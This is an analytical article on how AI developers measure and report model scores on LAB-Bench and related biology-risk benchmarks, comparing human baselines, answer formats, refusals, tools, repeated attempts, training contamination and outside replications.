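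On the tacit-knowledge test, the 80th percentile was 6 points above the median and the consensus was 23 points above it, so the 12-point gap on ProtocolQA could reflect either measure. A correction seems the most likely explanation, though there is little evidence for it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the 19 individual scores.

The threshold is 54 percent under both names, so no model's result changes, but the meaning of falling short does. If 54 percent is the 80th percentile, about four of the 19 scientists scored higher on their own, and a model that reached it would be as good as a strong individual. If it is the consensus, perhaps none of them reached it alone. A model could then outperform every scientist in the group and still be "below the expert baseline", just as a model scoring 75 percent would beat all five invented experts but not their vote.

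A consensus score of 54 percent would also be a bad sign for the test, because the experts' most common answer would have differed from the reference answer on nearly half the questions. Either these questions are extremely hard or the reference answers are too narrow.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol compares with individual experts

If the July label is right, the median and the 80th percentile give a rough estimate of how many of the scientists GPT-5.6 Sol would beat. In a bell curve, the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the median, so if the scientists' scores follow one, the 12-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 43.5 percent would then beat about 54 percent of the scientists, or roughly 10 of the 19. GPT-6 Astra's 41.36 percent would be just below the median.

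These positions are imprecise because the sample is only 19 people. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error is about 8 points for the median and 9 points for the 80th percentile. The true median for scientists of this kind could be from 34 to 50 percent, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5-point lead is very weak evidence that it outperforms the median scientist. The threshold could be from 45 to 63 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores just below that range, so it probably falls short of the stronger experts, but perhaps not by much.

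In April 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 43 percent for a version of o3 that could browse the web and had no training to refuse requests. This was the only model in the comparison to beat the median. In July, OpenAI plotted a lower score for the same model, which left every model below the median. It explained that it had made "further decontamination efforts", meaning that it had done more to stop answers found online from counting.

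### How removing the options changed the result

In 2024, o1-preview scored slightly above human experts on ProtocolQA. In 2026, OpenAI reported that the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored below them. The change in format and the choice of human baseline explain the reversal.

| Model | Format | Model's score | Human figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Multiple choice | 81% | 79%, FutureHouse's experts | +2 |
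| Deep research with browsing, February 2025 | Free text | 28% | 42%, median of OpenAI's experts | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Multiple choice | 90.7% | 79%, FutureHouse's experts | +12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Free text | 43.5% | 42%, median of OpenAI's experts | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Free text | 43.5% | 54%, OpenAI's threshold | −10.5 |

The effect of the format is clearest in the first two rows, which are only five months apart. Without the answer options, people scored about 37 points lower, at 42 percent instead of 79, and models scored about 53 points lower. These figures are rough because the two rows cover different people and different models. But they suggest that multiple choice had inflated the models' scores more than the experts', and that without it the models of early 2025 were well behind the experts.

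By July 2026, OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had roughly reached the level of a typical expert on the free-text version of the test. It looks worse than o1-preview did because OpenAI now compares it with the better experts. FutureHouse's 79 percent appears to be an average for its group, so it should be compared with the free-text median of 42 percent, not the 54 percent threshold. On that basis, o1-preview was also about level with a typical expert on its own version of the test.

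Human scores on SecureBio's virology questions also depend on format. In 2025, OpenAI asked models to pick one answer from a list and reported an average human score of 40 percent. It no longer asks for a single answer and now cites a human average of 22.1 percent. Comparing a new model's score with the old human average would make the model look much weaker than it is.

A human baseline can partly correct for such differences in difficulty. Planned Obsolescence noted that o1-preview scored 36 percent on BioLP-Bench, another test on laboratory protocols, where experts scored 38 percent. The model scored more than twice as high on ProtocolQA, but it performed about as well as people on both tests.

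The correction did not work as well for GPT-4o, which scored 72 percent as high as the experts on ProtocolQA but only 45 percent as high on BioLP-Bench. Guessing probably contributed, since it raises low multiple-choice scores more than high ones. The experts also differed. BioLP-Bench used graduate students, while FutureHouse used PhD-level scientists.

### What the developers concluded

ProtocolQA is one of OpenAI's four indicators for the High level. Each indicator has its own threshold, taken from a different group of people.

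| Test | Threshold | Measure | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Estimated 80th percentile | 36 virologists |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 80th percentile, formerly "consensus" | 19 PhD scientists |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Consensus | Not stated |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile | 12 PhD scientists |

The tacit-knowledge test has a stricter threshold than the other tests, which use the 80th percentile. Using that percentile here too would lower the threshold from 80 percent to 63 percent. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 percent, enough to pass only the lower threshold. Astra passes both when OpenAI counts its refusals as correct, so the choice of threshold did not change Astra's result.

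Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI wrote that further laboratory studies with people might change its precautionary High rating. OpenAI has not said how many of the four a model must pass, or whether passing ProtocolQA would count for more than passing a test it considers saturated.

OpenAI's decisions in 2025 suggest that human baselines have not been decisive. In April, it concluded that o3 and o4-mini were below High. The models scored above the average person on virology, above the 80th percentile but below the consensus on tacit knowledge, and below the consensus on ProtocolQA. In July, ChatGPT agent scored above and below the same baselines, but OpenAI treated it as High, while acknowledging that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

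OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could add up to crossing it. It also had evidence from people who used the system. SecureBio's staff found that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at identifying the most effective ways to cause harm. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

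Anthropic's old criterion required human-level scores on all four subsets, so the result depended on the subset where the model did worst compared with people, which for Claude was FigQA. An error in a single human score could therefore change the result. If FutureHouse's experts had been less careful with figures and scored 65 percent on FigQA, Claude Opus 4.5 would have met the criterion in November 2025.

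xAI gives no human scores for its LAB-Bench results in 2026. xAI does not say what score would count as one of its "review triggers" or what the review would involve. It also describes Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, as "solid but sub-threshold" without stating the threshold. On the virology questions, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 percent, more than twice the 31 percent that OpenAI uses. xAI may have a good reason for a higher bar, but outsiders cannot check the claim without knowing where the bar is.

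### Righetti's criticism of the o1-preview tests

In September 2024, OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, up from "low" for GPT-4o. A "high" rating would have required OpenAI to withhold the model until safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI argued that the model could not meaningfully help novices because making such a weapon requires hands-on skills that a model cannot replace. OpenAI had not finished its laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests.

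In his Planned Obsolescence post about o1-preview, Luca Righetti argued that the three tests did not support OpenAI's conclusion. In his view, a test can show that a model is unable to help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails it. Failing a harder test proves little, because a model that cannot solve expert problems might still coach a beginner well.

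He thought ProtocolQA met the condition about difficulty, since troubleshooting with answer options is easier than real laboratory work. But o1-preview did not fail. OpenAI's main chart showed 74.5 percent for a near-final version of the model, below the 79 percent scored by experts with access to Google, while the text gave 81 percent for the final version. OpenAI did not mention the experts' score, so a reader of the system card would not have learned that the model had matched them.

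The near-final o1-preview scored 69.1 percent on the tacit-knowledge test, for which OpenAI published no human score. Righetti pointed out that the answer keys of difficult tests often contain errors. Only 74 percent of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had uncontroversially correct answers. He argued that if the tacit-knowledge test had similar flaws, a score of 69 percent might already match an expert's.

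CloningScenarios was the only one of the three with a clear gap between the model and the experts. Righetti doubted that passing this test was easier than helping a novice. FutureHouse wrote the questions to be hard for professionals, and some weapons do not need cloning. The model also had to solve each problem in one attempt, without the DNA software the experts used, whereas a novice could work through it with the model piece by piece.

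OpenAI's later cards include some of the information he found missing, and it mostly strengthens his case. Two months after his post, OpenAI published the expert median of 57 percent for the tacit-knowledge test and reported that every model it tested scored higher. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview had beaten a typical expert on that test as well as on ProtocolQA. It still scored below the consensus of 80 percent.

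In OpenAI's defense, Righetti's two conditions are hard to meet. As models improve, fewer tests are both easy enough to be relevant and hard enough for a model to fail. A developer that accepted his rule would soon have to stop using question sets to rule out danger. OpenAI has since moved roughly in that direction. In 2024 it treated inconclusive tests as compatible with a lower rating, but since July 2025 it has applied the High safeguards without waiting for proof that they are needed.

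### Epoch AI's criticism

Righetti objected to treating a model as safe when its results did not show that it had failed. Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI in June 2025, warned against concluding that a model is dangerous because it scores well. By then, models had overtaken human experts on most of the public benchmarks, after scoring mostly below them in early 2023. Ho and Berg considered low scores on such benchmarks a good sign and high scores "highly ambiguous".

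Ho and Berg also objected to treating a human score as the top of the scale. They thought Anthropic was probably mistaken to call the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, since the best result at the time was 43.8 percent. A saturated test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, and scores on this test could still rise substantially. Similarly, a model can exceed the human score of 60 percent on CloningScenarios and still get a third of the questions wrong.

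Skeptics object that some laboratory skill is physical and comes only with practice, and that a would-be attacker also needs equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. The tests that Ho and Berg reviewed left both objections largely unanswered. Ho and Berg found the objections reasonable but not strong enough to dismiss the risk. They concluded that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the tests could not rule out the danger.

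One of their complaints was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not set clear risk thresholds for individual tests. OpenAI now publishes a threshold for each of its four High indicators, which is an improvement, but it has not explained why the 80th percentile of PhD scientists is the right level. A model might need to perform much better than that to make up for a novice's poor lab skills, or it might be useful to a novice at a much lower level.

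### The missing novice baseline

The High level concerns novices, but every human baseline on LAB-Bench comes from experts. These baselines can be used to compare the quality of the model's advice with a professional's, but not to measure how well a novice could do without the model or how much of its advice a novice could use.

Planned Obsolescence cites an OpenAI test in which novices answered long written questions about biology. They scored 20 to 30 percent with only the internet and 50 to 70 percent with GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0 percent on what seems to be the same test, although the questions or the scoring may have changed. If neither changed, the model's own score was a very poor indicator of how much it helped people.

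The other study is the 2025 laboratory trial, in which access to models made no clear difference to how many novices completed the work. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the group behind the trial, reports that many experts had predicted a larger effect. Models of that period already scored well above experts on some written tests. Justen found that o3 did twice as well as virologists on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Models therefore passed a human baseline on written tests before they gave novices any large benefit in the laboratory, at least for the people and models in this trial.

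A developer could collect a novice baseline for ProtocolQA at little cost by giving the 108 free-text questions to two groups of novices, one with internet access only and one with the model as well. If the group with the model scored 45 percent and the other group 15 percent, the model would be bringing novices up to the level of a typical PhD scientist in diagnosing errors in written protocols. If both groups scored 15 percent, the model's score would be poor evidence of its value to novices, regardless of how experts had scored.

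## Tools, refusals and other test conditions

GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36 percent on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, or 45.37 percent if its refusals count as correct answers. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, counting refusals as correct raises Astra's score from 63.33 to 90 percent. Tools, repeated attempts, reasoning effort and earlier exposure to the questions can also change a score, even when the questions and answer format stay the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI handled these conditions differently and did not report many of them.

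### Refusals

A model gets no credit for a question it refuses to answer on safety grounds, even if it could have answered correctly. A low score may therefore reflect refusals rather than lack of ability, which is a problem if the developer uses the score to rule out danger.

OpenAI deals with this by calculating a second score. It identifies the refusals and counts each one as a success. The result is an upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. If a is the ordinary accuracy and r is the share of attempts that the model refused, then

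upper bound = a + r

A middle estimate assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others:

estimate = a / (1 − r)

The table applies this to Astra's four tests for the High level. The refusal rates and estimates are calculated from OpenAI's two scores, on the assumption that every refusal counts as wrong in the ordinary score.

| Test | Ordinary score | Refusals counted as correct | Implied refusal rate | Middle estimate | Threshold |
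|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 7% | 60% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.36% | 45.37% | 4% | 43% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 27% | 86% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 15% | 57% | 36.4% |

Refusals affect scores least on ProtocolQA, probably because its protocols are harmless, and refusals cannot explain why Astra falls short of the threshold on that test. They have the largest effect on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers the stages of making a biological weapon. Astra apparently refused 16 of that test's 60 questions and would have needed to answer 10 of those 16 correctly to reach 80 percent.

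The adjusted score is a poor way to rank models, because a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. In the GPT-5.6 family, the lower-cost Terra had the highest adjusted score on tacit knowledge, 84.1 percent, ahead of the flagship Sol. Terra's lead may reflect greater knowledge or just more refusals. OpenAI also charted an unadjusted score for the older GPT-5.4 on that test and acknowledged that this made the model look weak. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent before the adjustment and 83.8 percent after it.

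The same mistake is possible on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes the adjustment only for the tacit-knowledge test, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 43.5 percent on ProtocolQA is probably an ordinary score. Astra's ordinary score is about two points lower than that, but its adjusted score is about two points higher. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. OpenAI reported that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributed the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training.

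xAI turns safeguards off instead. Unless it states otherwise, xAI ran the biology tests for Grok 4.6 without "production safeguards". But its protections include training the model to refuse, as well as system prompts and filters, and it reported results for the final deployed version of the model. xAI can switch off a filter for a test, but it cannot switch off what the model learned in training. Grok 4.6 could therefore probably still refuse some questions. It refused 90.7 percent of the most sensitive queries in BioUseBench, an internal test in the same chapter, although xAI may have turned the safeguards back on for that one. Refusals are unlikely to matter much for ordinary lab protocols, but xAI published no refusal count for its LAB-Bench tests.

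Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" models, which have no safeguards or harmlessness training. For Claude Opus 4.5, it took the highest score on each biology test from multiple versions of the model, including helpful-only ones, but did not say which version achieved the LAB-Bench score.

Helpful-only versions do not always score highest. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that the final, safety-trained versions of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than helpful-only versions on one virology task. On another task, it used a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 for the part that the main model refused. Anthropic did not say which versions produced the card's LAB-Bench results.

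OpenAI also has a helpful-only version of Astra, which it used for tests of the Critical level. Running that version on ProtocolQA would replace the upper bound with a measurement. The result might be lower than the standard version's score, since the two versions can differ in more than refusals. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, while the standard version scored 0.40.

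### Tools

Software makes many sequence questions easy. A question might ask for the GC content of the short sequence from the earlier example, CCATGGCTTGGAAATAAGC, which is the share of its letters that are G or C. The answer is 9 out of 19, or 47 percent. A model that miscounts by one letter will answer 42 or 53 percent, while a one-line program gets it right every time, even for a sequence of 5,000 letters.

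Laurent and colleagues ran each model on LABBench2 with and without tools, mainly web search and code execution. Tools substantially raised scores on SeqQA2 and CloningQA and narrowed the differences between models. The gains were especially large on questions that involve calculation, such as GC content and enzyme kinetics.

Tools also affected which form of a question was easier. With tools, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better on cloning tasks when the DNA sequence came as a file than when it was in the prompt. This is probably because these sequences often run to 3,000 letters or more, and a program can read a file without the model having to copy the sequence out. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores on the file versions were artificially low because the interface Laurent and colleagues used for it did not accept the right file types.

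Although LABBench2 has different questions, these gains suggest that SeqQA scores with and without code execution measure different things. Scores with code mostly reflect whether the model can write and use a short program, while scores without it reflect whether the model can keep track of a long string of letters.

The developers disclosed different amounts about tools:

- **Anthropic** gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 no search or bioinformatics tools on LAB-Bench, apart from image cropping for Claude Opus 4.5 on FigQA. This was an exception to its usual practice of giving models search and research tools for knowledge tests.
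- **OpenAI** did not state whether GPT-5.6 or Astra had tools on ProtocolQA. It was more specific about a test on viral shells, for which the models had a Python environment and web search.
- **xAI** reported tools for Grok 4.6 only on BixBench, its bioinformatics test.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3 to 5 points higher than Grok 4.6 on the pooled questions. If Grok 4.6 was able to run code during the test, the gap between the two models without tools could be larger.

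In a risk assessment, the model should have the same tools a user would have. A novice with a commercial chatbot can usually get it to search the web and run code, so a low score without tools is weak evidence that the product is safe. By November 2025, the lack of tools hardly mattered for Claude on SeqQA and CloningScenarios, because it had scored above the human baseline without them.

How a developer deploys a model may also affect its scores. xAI tested two versions of Grok 4, one for software developers and one for its consumer apps, with safeguards removed from both. On the text-only virology questions, the developer version scored 60 percent and the consumer version 71 percent. On BioLP-Bench, the developer version scored higher, with 47 percent to the consumer version's 44 percent. xAI did not explain the differences, and some of them may be due to chance.

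### Attempts and reasoning effort

Suppose a model gets a question right in 40 percent of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. If the developer averages over many attempts, the model scores 0.4 of a point on the question. If the developer takes the most common answer, as OpenAI did for o1-preview on CloningScenarios, the model scores zero. If the developer gives credit when any of five attempts is right, the model has a 92 percent chance of scoring a full point (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92).

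On Anthropic's set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Claude Sonnet 4's scores were 0.37 and 0.74. Anthropic considered the average more faithful, since an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is weaker for protocol troubleshooting, where a novice can try a suggested fix and see whether the experiment works, although each try takes time and materials.

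OpenAI did not state how many times Astra attempted each ProtocolQA question. Three attempts would fit its score of 41.36 percent, which equals 134 out of 324. With ten or fewer complete runs, only three, six or nine can produce that score. Only about 3 percent of two-decimal percentages are possible with 324 attempts, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The adjusted score also fits three runs, at 147 out of 324, which would mean that Astra refused 13 times. However, OpenAI does not seem to use three runs for every test, because Astra's scores on the 322 virology questions fit five runs but not three.

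In the risk chapter for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic did not say how many times it ran the LAB-Bench tests. The model's scores on ProtocolQA, SeqQA and CloningScenarios are each consistent with a whole number of correct answers in a single run through the public questions. The FigQA score of 0.6924 is not, but it is consistent with three runs.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plotted each model's scores at several effort levels, so readers can see whether more thinking helps. In the text, however, OpenAI gives only one number per test and does not state the effort level at which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5 percent.

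If that number is the highest point on the curve, picking the best of several runs could have raised it by a point or two, about as much as Sol's lead over Astra.

xAI tested Grok 4.6 on biology only at high effort, although the model also has an "xhigh" setting. On the four other tests for which xAI reported both settings, xhigh added between 0.6 and 7 points. Those tests cover coding and engineering, so the gain on biology could be different. High was the top setting for Grok 4.5, so the comparison between the two Grok models holds the name of the setting constant but does not show the newer model at its best.

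Anthropic ran all four subsets with extended thinking, its name for longer reasoning, but published a reasoning budget only for FigQA.

### Exposure in training

Anyone can download the public LAB-Bench questions and answers. Inspect Evals lists copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A developer that trains on web text therefore has to remove them from its training data.

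Anthropic described three filters for the training data of Claude Opus 4.5:

1. It removed any document with exact copies of at least five question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark.
2. For longer tests, it compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens in a document with the benchmark, and dropped the document if more than 40 percent of these runs matched.
3. It removed documents containing a canary string, a distinctive code that benchmark writers include so that developers can find and exclude their material.

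Each filter has gaps. A web page that discusses four ProtocolQA questions would pass the five-pair rule, and a paraphrase that changes one token in every 20 would have no matching runs. Anthropic also searched the data by hand for the benchmarks it reported, and found that rephrased questions and solutions from AIME, a mathematics competition, remained. On one AIME problem, Claude Opus 4.5 calculated the fraction 27903/32768 and should then have added the numerator and denominator, but it wrote 237. That answer was correct but did not follow from the working, so the model had probably memorized it.

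Anthropic published no finding on whether LAB-Bench was contaminated. In May 2025, it did find that models could get very high scores on some computational biology tasks in another test by searching the literature or recalling what they had learned in training, although the tasks were supposed to test analysis.

OpenAI stated that its tacit-knowledge test is uncontaminated and that the TroubleshootingBench protocols are not online. It made no similar statement about ProtocolQA in the GPT-5.6 or Astra cards. Astra's results give some indirect evidence that it had not memorized ProtocolQA. Relative to experts, it did worse on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, and memorization should have had the opposite effect.

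xAI trained Grok 4.6 on web data up to January 2026 and on some later data from as recently as June 2026. It did not describe removing LAB-Bench or any other benchmark from that data, though it chose one of its coding tests partly because it was hard to contaminate.

Filtering benchmark text out of training data would not remove the published protocols on which ProtocolQA is based, which are legitimate training data. A model that has memorized the original protocol can identify the error from what changed, without working out why the experiment failed.

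A model with web search could also find the answers during the test. Anthropic checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. It flagged correct answers if the model had visited a site known to host answers, including Hugging Face. It then reviewed the flagged answers by hand and marked confirmed cases as wrong. A developer that runs LAB-Bench with search would need a similar check.

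### Errors in the answer key

In these cards, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI reported no audit of the LAB-Bench answers. High scores set a rough limit on how many could be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answer as the ProtocolQA key on 98 of 108 questions. If more than ten of the official answers were wrong, the model must have chosen at least one of those wrong answers. It could have done so by guessing, by making the same mistake as the question writer, or by memorizing the key. Questions whose official answers are known to be wrong would therefore be a useful test for contamination, since a model that reasons well should answer them differently from the key.

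The limit is looser for CloningScenarios, where Claude disagreed with the answer key on 8 of 33 questions. SeqQA questions follow templates, so one faulty template could make many questions faulty.

Tests in other fields show how much errors in tasks and grading can affect scores. When Anthropic corrected the airline part of a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers on a web research test with a new grading prompt, the score rose from 70.12 to 72.89 percent. The second case is closer to ProtocolQA Open-Ended, where a grader has to interpret free text.

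### What each developer disclosed

The table covers the last Anthropic card to report results for all four subsets and the latest LAB-Bench results from OpenAI and xAI. Entries that begin with "fits" are inferred from the published percentages.

| Condition | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | xAI, Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | FigQA, ProtocolQA, SeqQA, CloningScenarios | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Pooled multiple choice and ProtocolQA Open-Ended |
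| Prompt | Ten solved examples, none for FigQA | Short free-text answer; exact wording not given | Open-ended test asks for the most important mistake; exact wording not given |
| Grader | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tools | No search or bioinformatics tools; image cropping for FigQA | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attempts | Not stated; fits one run, or three for FigQA | Not stated; fits three runs | Not stated |
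| Reasoning effort | Extended thinking | Several levels charted; level behind the stated score not given | High, which is not the top setting |
| Safeguard state | Best score from several versions, some helpful-only | Model can refuse; second score counts refusals as correct | Production safeguards off; trained refusals not mentioned |
| Question count | Not stated; fits the full public subsets | 108 | Not stated; fits 54 or 108 for the open-ended test |
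| Error bars | 95 percent intervals for FigQA in the capabilities chapter | None stated | None stated |

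## Checking comparisons against tests run under one setup

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the human baseline on three of the four LAB-Bench subsets it tested. SeqQA was almost certainly one of them. That autumn, an outside group tested many companies' models on SeqQA. The best score was GPT-5's 71.5 percent, below the human score of 79 percent. Both reports can be accurate, because the two organizations may have set up the test differently. An outside group that runs every model the same way removes differences in setup between developers, but it still makes its own choices about prompts, tools and grading.

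### What outside groups have tested

The SeqQA result comes from *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* (Concordia AI, 2025), which summarizes tests of models from 15 developers. Concordia AI used two LAB-Bench subsets, SeqQA and CloningScenarios. On CloningScenarios, two models scored above the human experts, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on. On BioLP-Bench, a separate test of laboratory protocols, four models did, including OpenAI's small model o4-mini.

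Justen's 2025 study covered several general biology tests and three LAB-Bench subsets: LitQA2, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios. On some of the general biology tests, models stopped improving well below 100 percent. In a passage quoted in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), Justen took this as a sign of saturation and of errors in the questions or answers. A developer that tests only its own models would have trouble noticing such errors, because a plateau at 85 percent, for example, could reflect the limits of those models. Errors in the answer key become the more likely explanation if every company's models plateau at the same score.

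RAND, a US research organization, has tested more models than most groups, and its analyses had covered more than 30 by June 2025, according to Ho and Berg. Ho and Berg took scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) from a 2025 RAND paper by Dev and colleagues. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz, so these scores are a poor check on what developers report about troubleshooting or cloning.

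Government tests have been less frequent. The US and UK AI institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of only one other evaluation the institutes had publicized, a May 2024 test of unnamed models. Two named models are too few to check a series of system cards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* now tracks results over time, but it uses the institute's own biology questions, on which human experts scored 38 percent. It can confirm that models have overtaken PhD-level biologists on written questions, but not that a particular LAB-Bench score is right.

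The closest thing to a common LAB-Bench test for 2026 is LABBench2, for which Laurent and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without tools. Even there, one model's lead without tools may nearly disappear when the models can use them, and a common setup can put one model at a disadvantage, as the file problem with GPT-5.2 Pro showed. The group was also not entirely independent of the developers, since one member consulted for Anthropic.

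SecureBio has a public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. It includes the Virology Capabilities Test, which several developers also report, and newer tests in which the model works as an agent. For virology, readers can therefore compare the companies' models without relying on their model cards.

### Outside scores next to developers' scores

Few models have both an outside score and a developer's score on the same test. The table includes two cases from the Virology Capabilities Test because the developer and the outside tester both published exact scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the source for both cases, and it compares the scores in OpenAI's card for o3 with SecureBio's own.

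| Model and test | Developer's result | Outside result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CloningScenarios | At or above the human 60% | Above the human experts | None visible |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SeqQA | At or above the human 79% | No higher than 71.5% | At least 7.5 points |
| o1, virology | 59% | 35% | 24 points |
| o3, virology | 59% | 44% | 15 points |

The SeqQA row depends on the inferences that FigQA was the subset on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short, and that Concordia AI ran the model on SeqQA as well as on CloningScenarios. Concordia AI's summary gives only the top SeqQA score, so the limit of 71.5 percent applies to Claude only if the second inference is correct.

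If both inferences hold, the gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points with 600 questions. Solved examples in the prompt, which Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.5 and may have used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, could explain much of the gap. SeqQA questions follow templates, so one solved example can show the exact procedure for answering dozens of others. Concordia AI's summary doesn't describe its prompts.

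The gap is large enough to change a ranking. OpenAI has not published a SeqQA score for GPT-5, so someone comparing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 might take Claude's result from Anthropic's card and GPT-5's from Concordia AI. Claude would then lead by at least 7.5 points, although GPT-5 had the top score in Concordia AI's tests.

On CloningScenarios, by contrast, Anthropic and Concordia AI both found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the human score. This is reassuring, but the human score is so low that they would agree even if one reported 61 percent and the other 100 percent.

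The virology gaps arose because OpenAI used the single-answer format, while SecureBio used the much harder one in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The questions also differed slightly, because OpenAI used an early version of the test. OpenAI's card showed o1 and o3 tied, while SecureBio found that o3 led by 9 points. If SecureBio used 322 questions, the number in OpenAI's latest version, the margin of error on that lead is about 7.5 points, so the lead is probably real.

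### Correcting for guessing

Readers often try to make scores from two formats comparable by subtracting the points a model could have gained by guessing. The virology scores are a good test of this correction because SecureBio's results show roughly what the corrected scores should be.

Suppose each of OpenAI's questions had four options. The formula used earlier for ProtocolQA then turns 59 percent into

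k = (4 × 0.59 − 1)/3 = 45 percent

o3 and o1 both scored 59 percent, so both have a corrected score of 45 percent. That is close to the 44 percent SecureBio measured for o3, but 10 points above the 35 percent it measured for o1. Changing the number of options in the formula doesn't help, because any formula that uses only the score and the number of options will give tied models the same corrected score. Such a formula can't recover a difference that the easier format has hidden.

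The formats differ in the knowledge they require as well as in the chance of a lucky guess. In the strawberry experiment, a student who knows only that cold alcohol makes DNA clump can pick that statement when asked for one correct answer. When asked for every correct answer, the student must also decide whether salt helped to free the DNA and whether a finer filter would have made a difference, and loses the mark if any decision is wrong. By this reading, o1 and o3 were about equally good at finding one true statement, but o3 was better at judging every statement.

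A format that leaves less room for guessing also isn't necessarily harder for models. Free-text questions leave the least room, yet Ho and Berg point out that models found the free-text version of the virology test easier than the version with several correct answers. A possible reason, suggested by McCaslin and colleagues, is that a model can sometimes make up for limited knowledge in free text by writing well.

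### Dividing by the human baseline

Another fix is to divide each model's score by the score of people who took the same version of the test. On multiple-choice ProtocolQA, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.7 percent and FutureHouse's biologists scored 79 percent, a ratio of 1.15. On OpenAI's free-text version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5 percent. Its ratio is 1.04 if the baseline is the median score of OpenAI's 19 scientists, and 0.81 if it is the 54 percent threshold. Claude's lead on this measure is therefore small or large depending on the human baseline used for GPT-5.6 Sol.

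The median is the fairer choice, but it doesn't make the ratios comparable, because the two baselines come from different people who may have worked under different conditions. The ratios also have different maximums, so equal ratios don't mean equally good results. A perfect score on the multiple-choice version is 1.27 times the human score, while a model needs 53 percent on the free-text version to reach the same ratio.

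The adjustment can be checked on o1 and o3. Each model's ratio to the human average should be about the same in both formats, because the model is the same. The human average is 40 percent when one answer is required and 22.1 percent when every correct answer is required. The table also gives results on Justen's normalized scale, where 0 means level with the experts.

| Measure | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
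| Ratio to the human score, one answer | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Ratio to the human score, every correct answer | 1.58 | 1.99 |
| Justen's scale, one answer | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Justen's scale, every correct answer | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The ratio works fairly well for o1 and badly for o3, while the opposite is true of Justen's scale. Someone who had tried only one of these models could have concluded that whichever method worked for it was sound.

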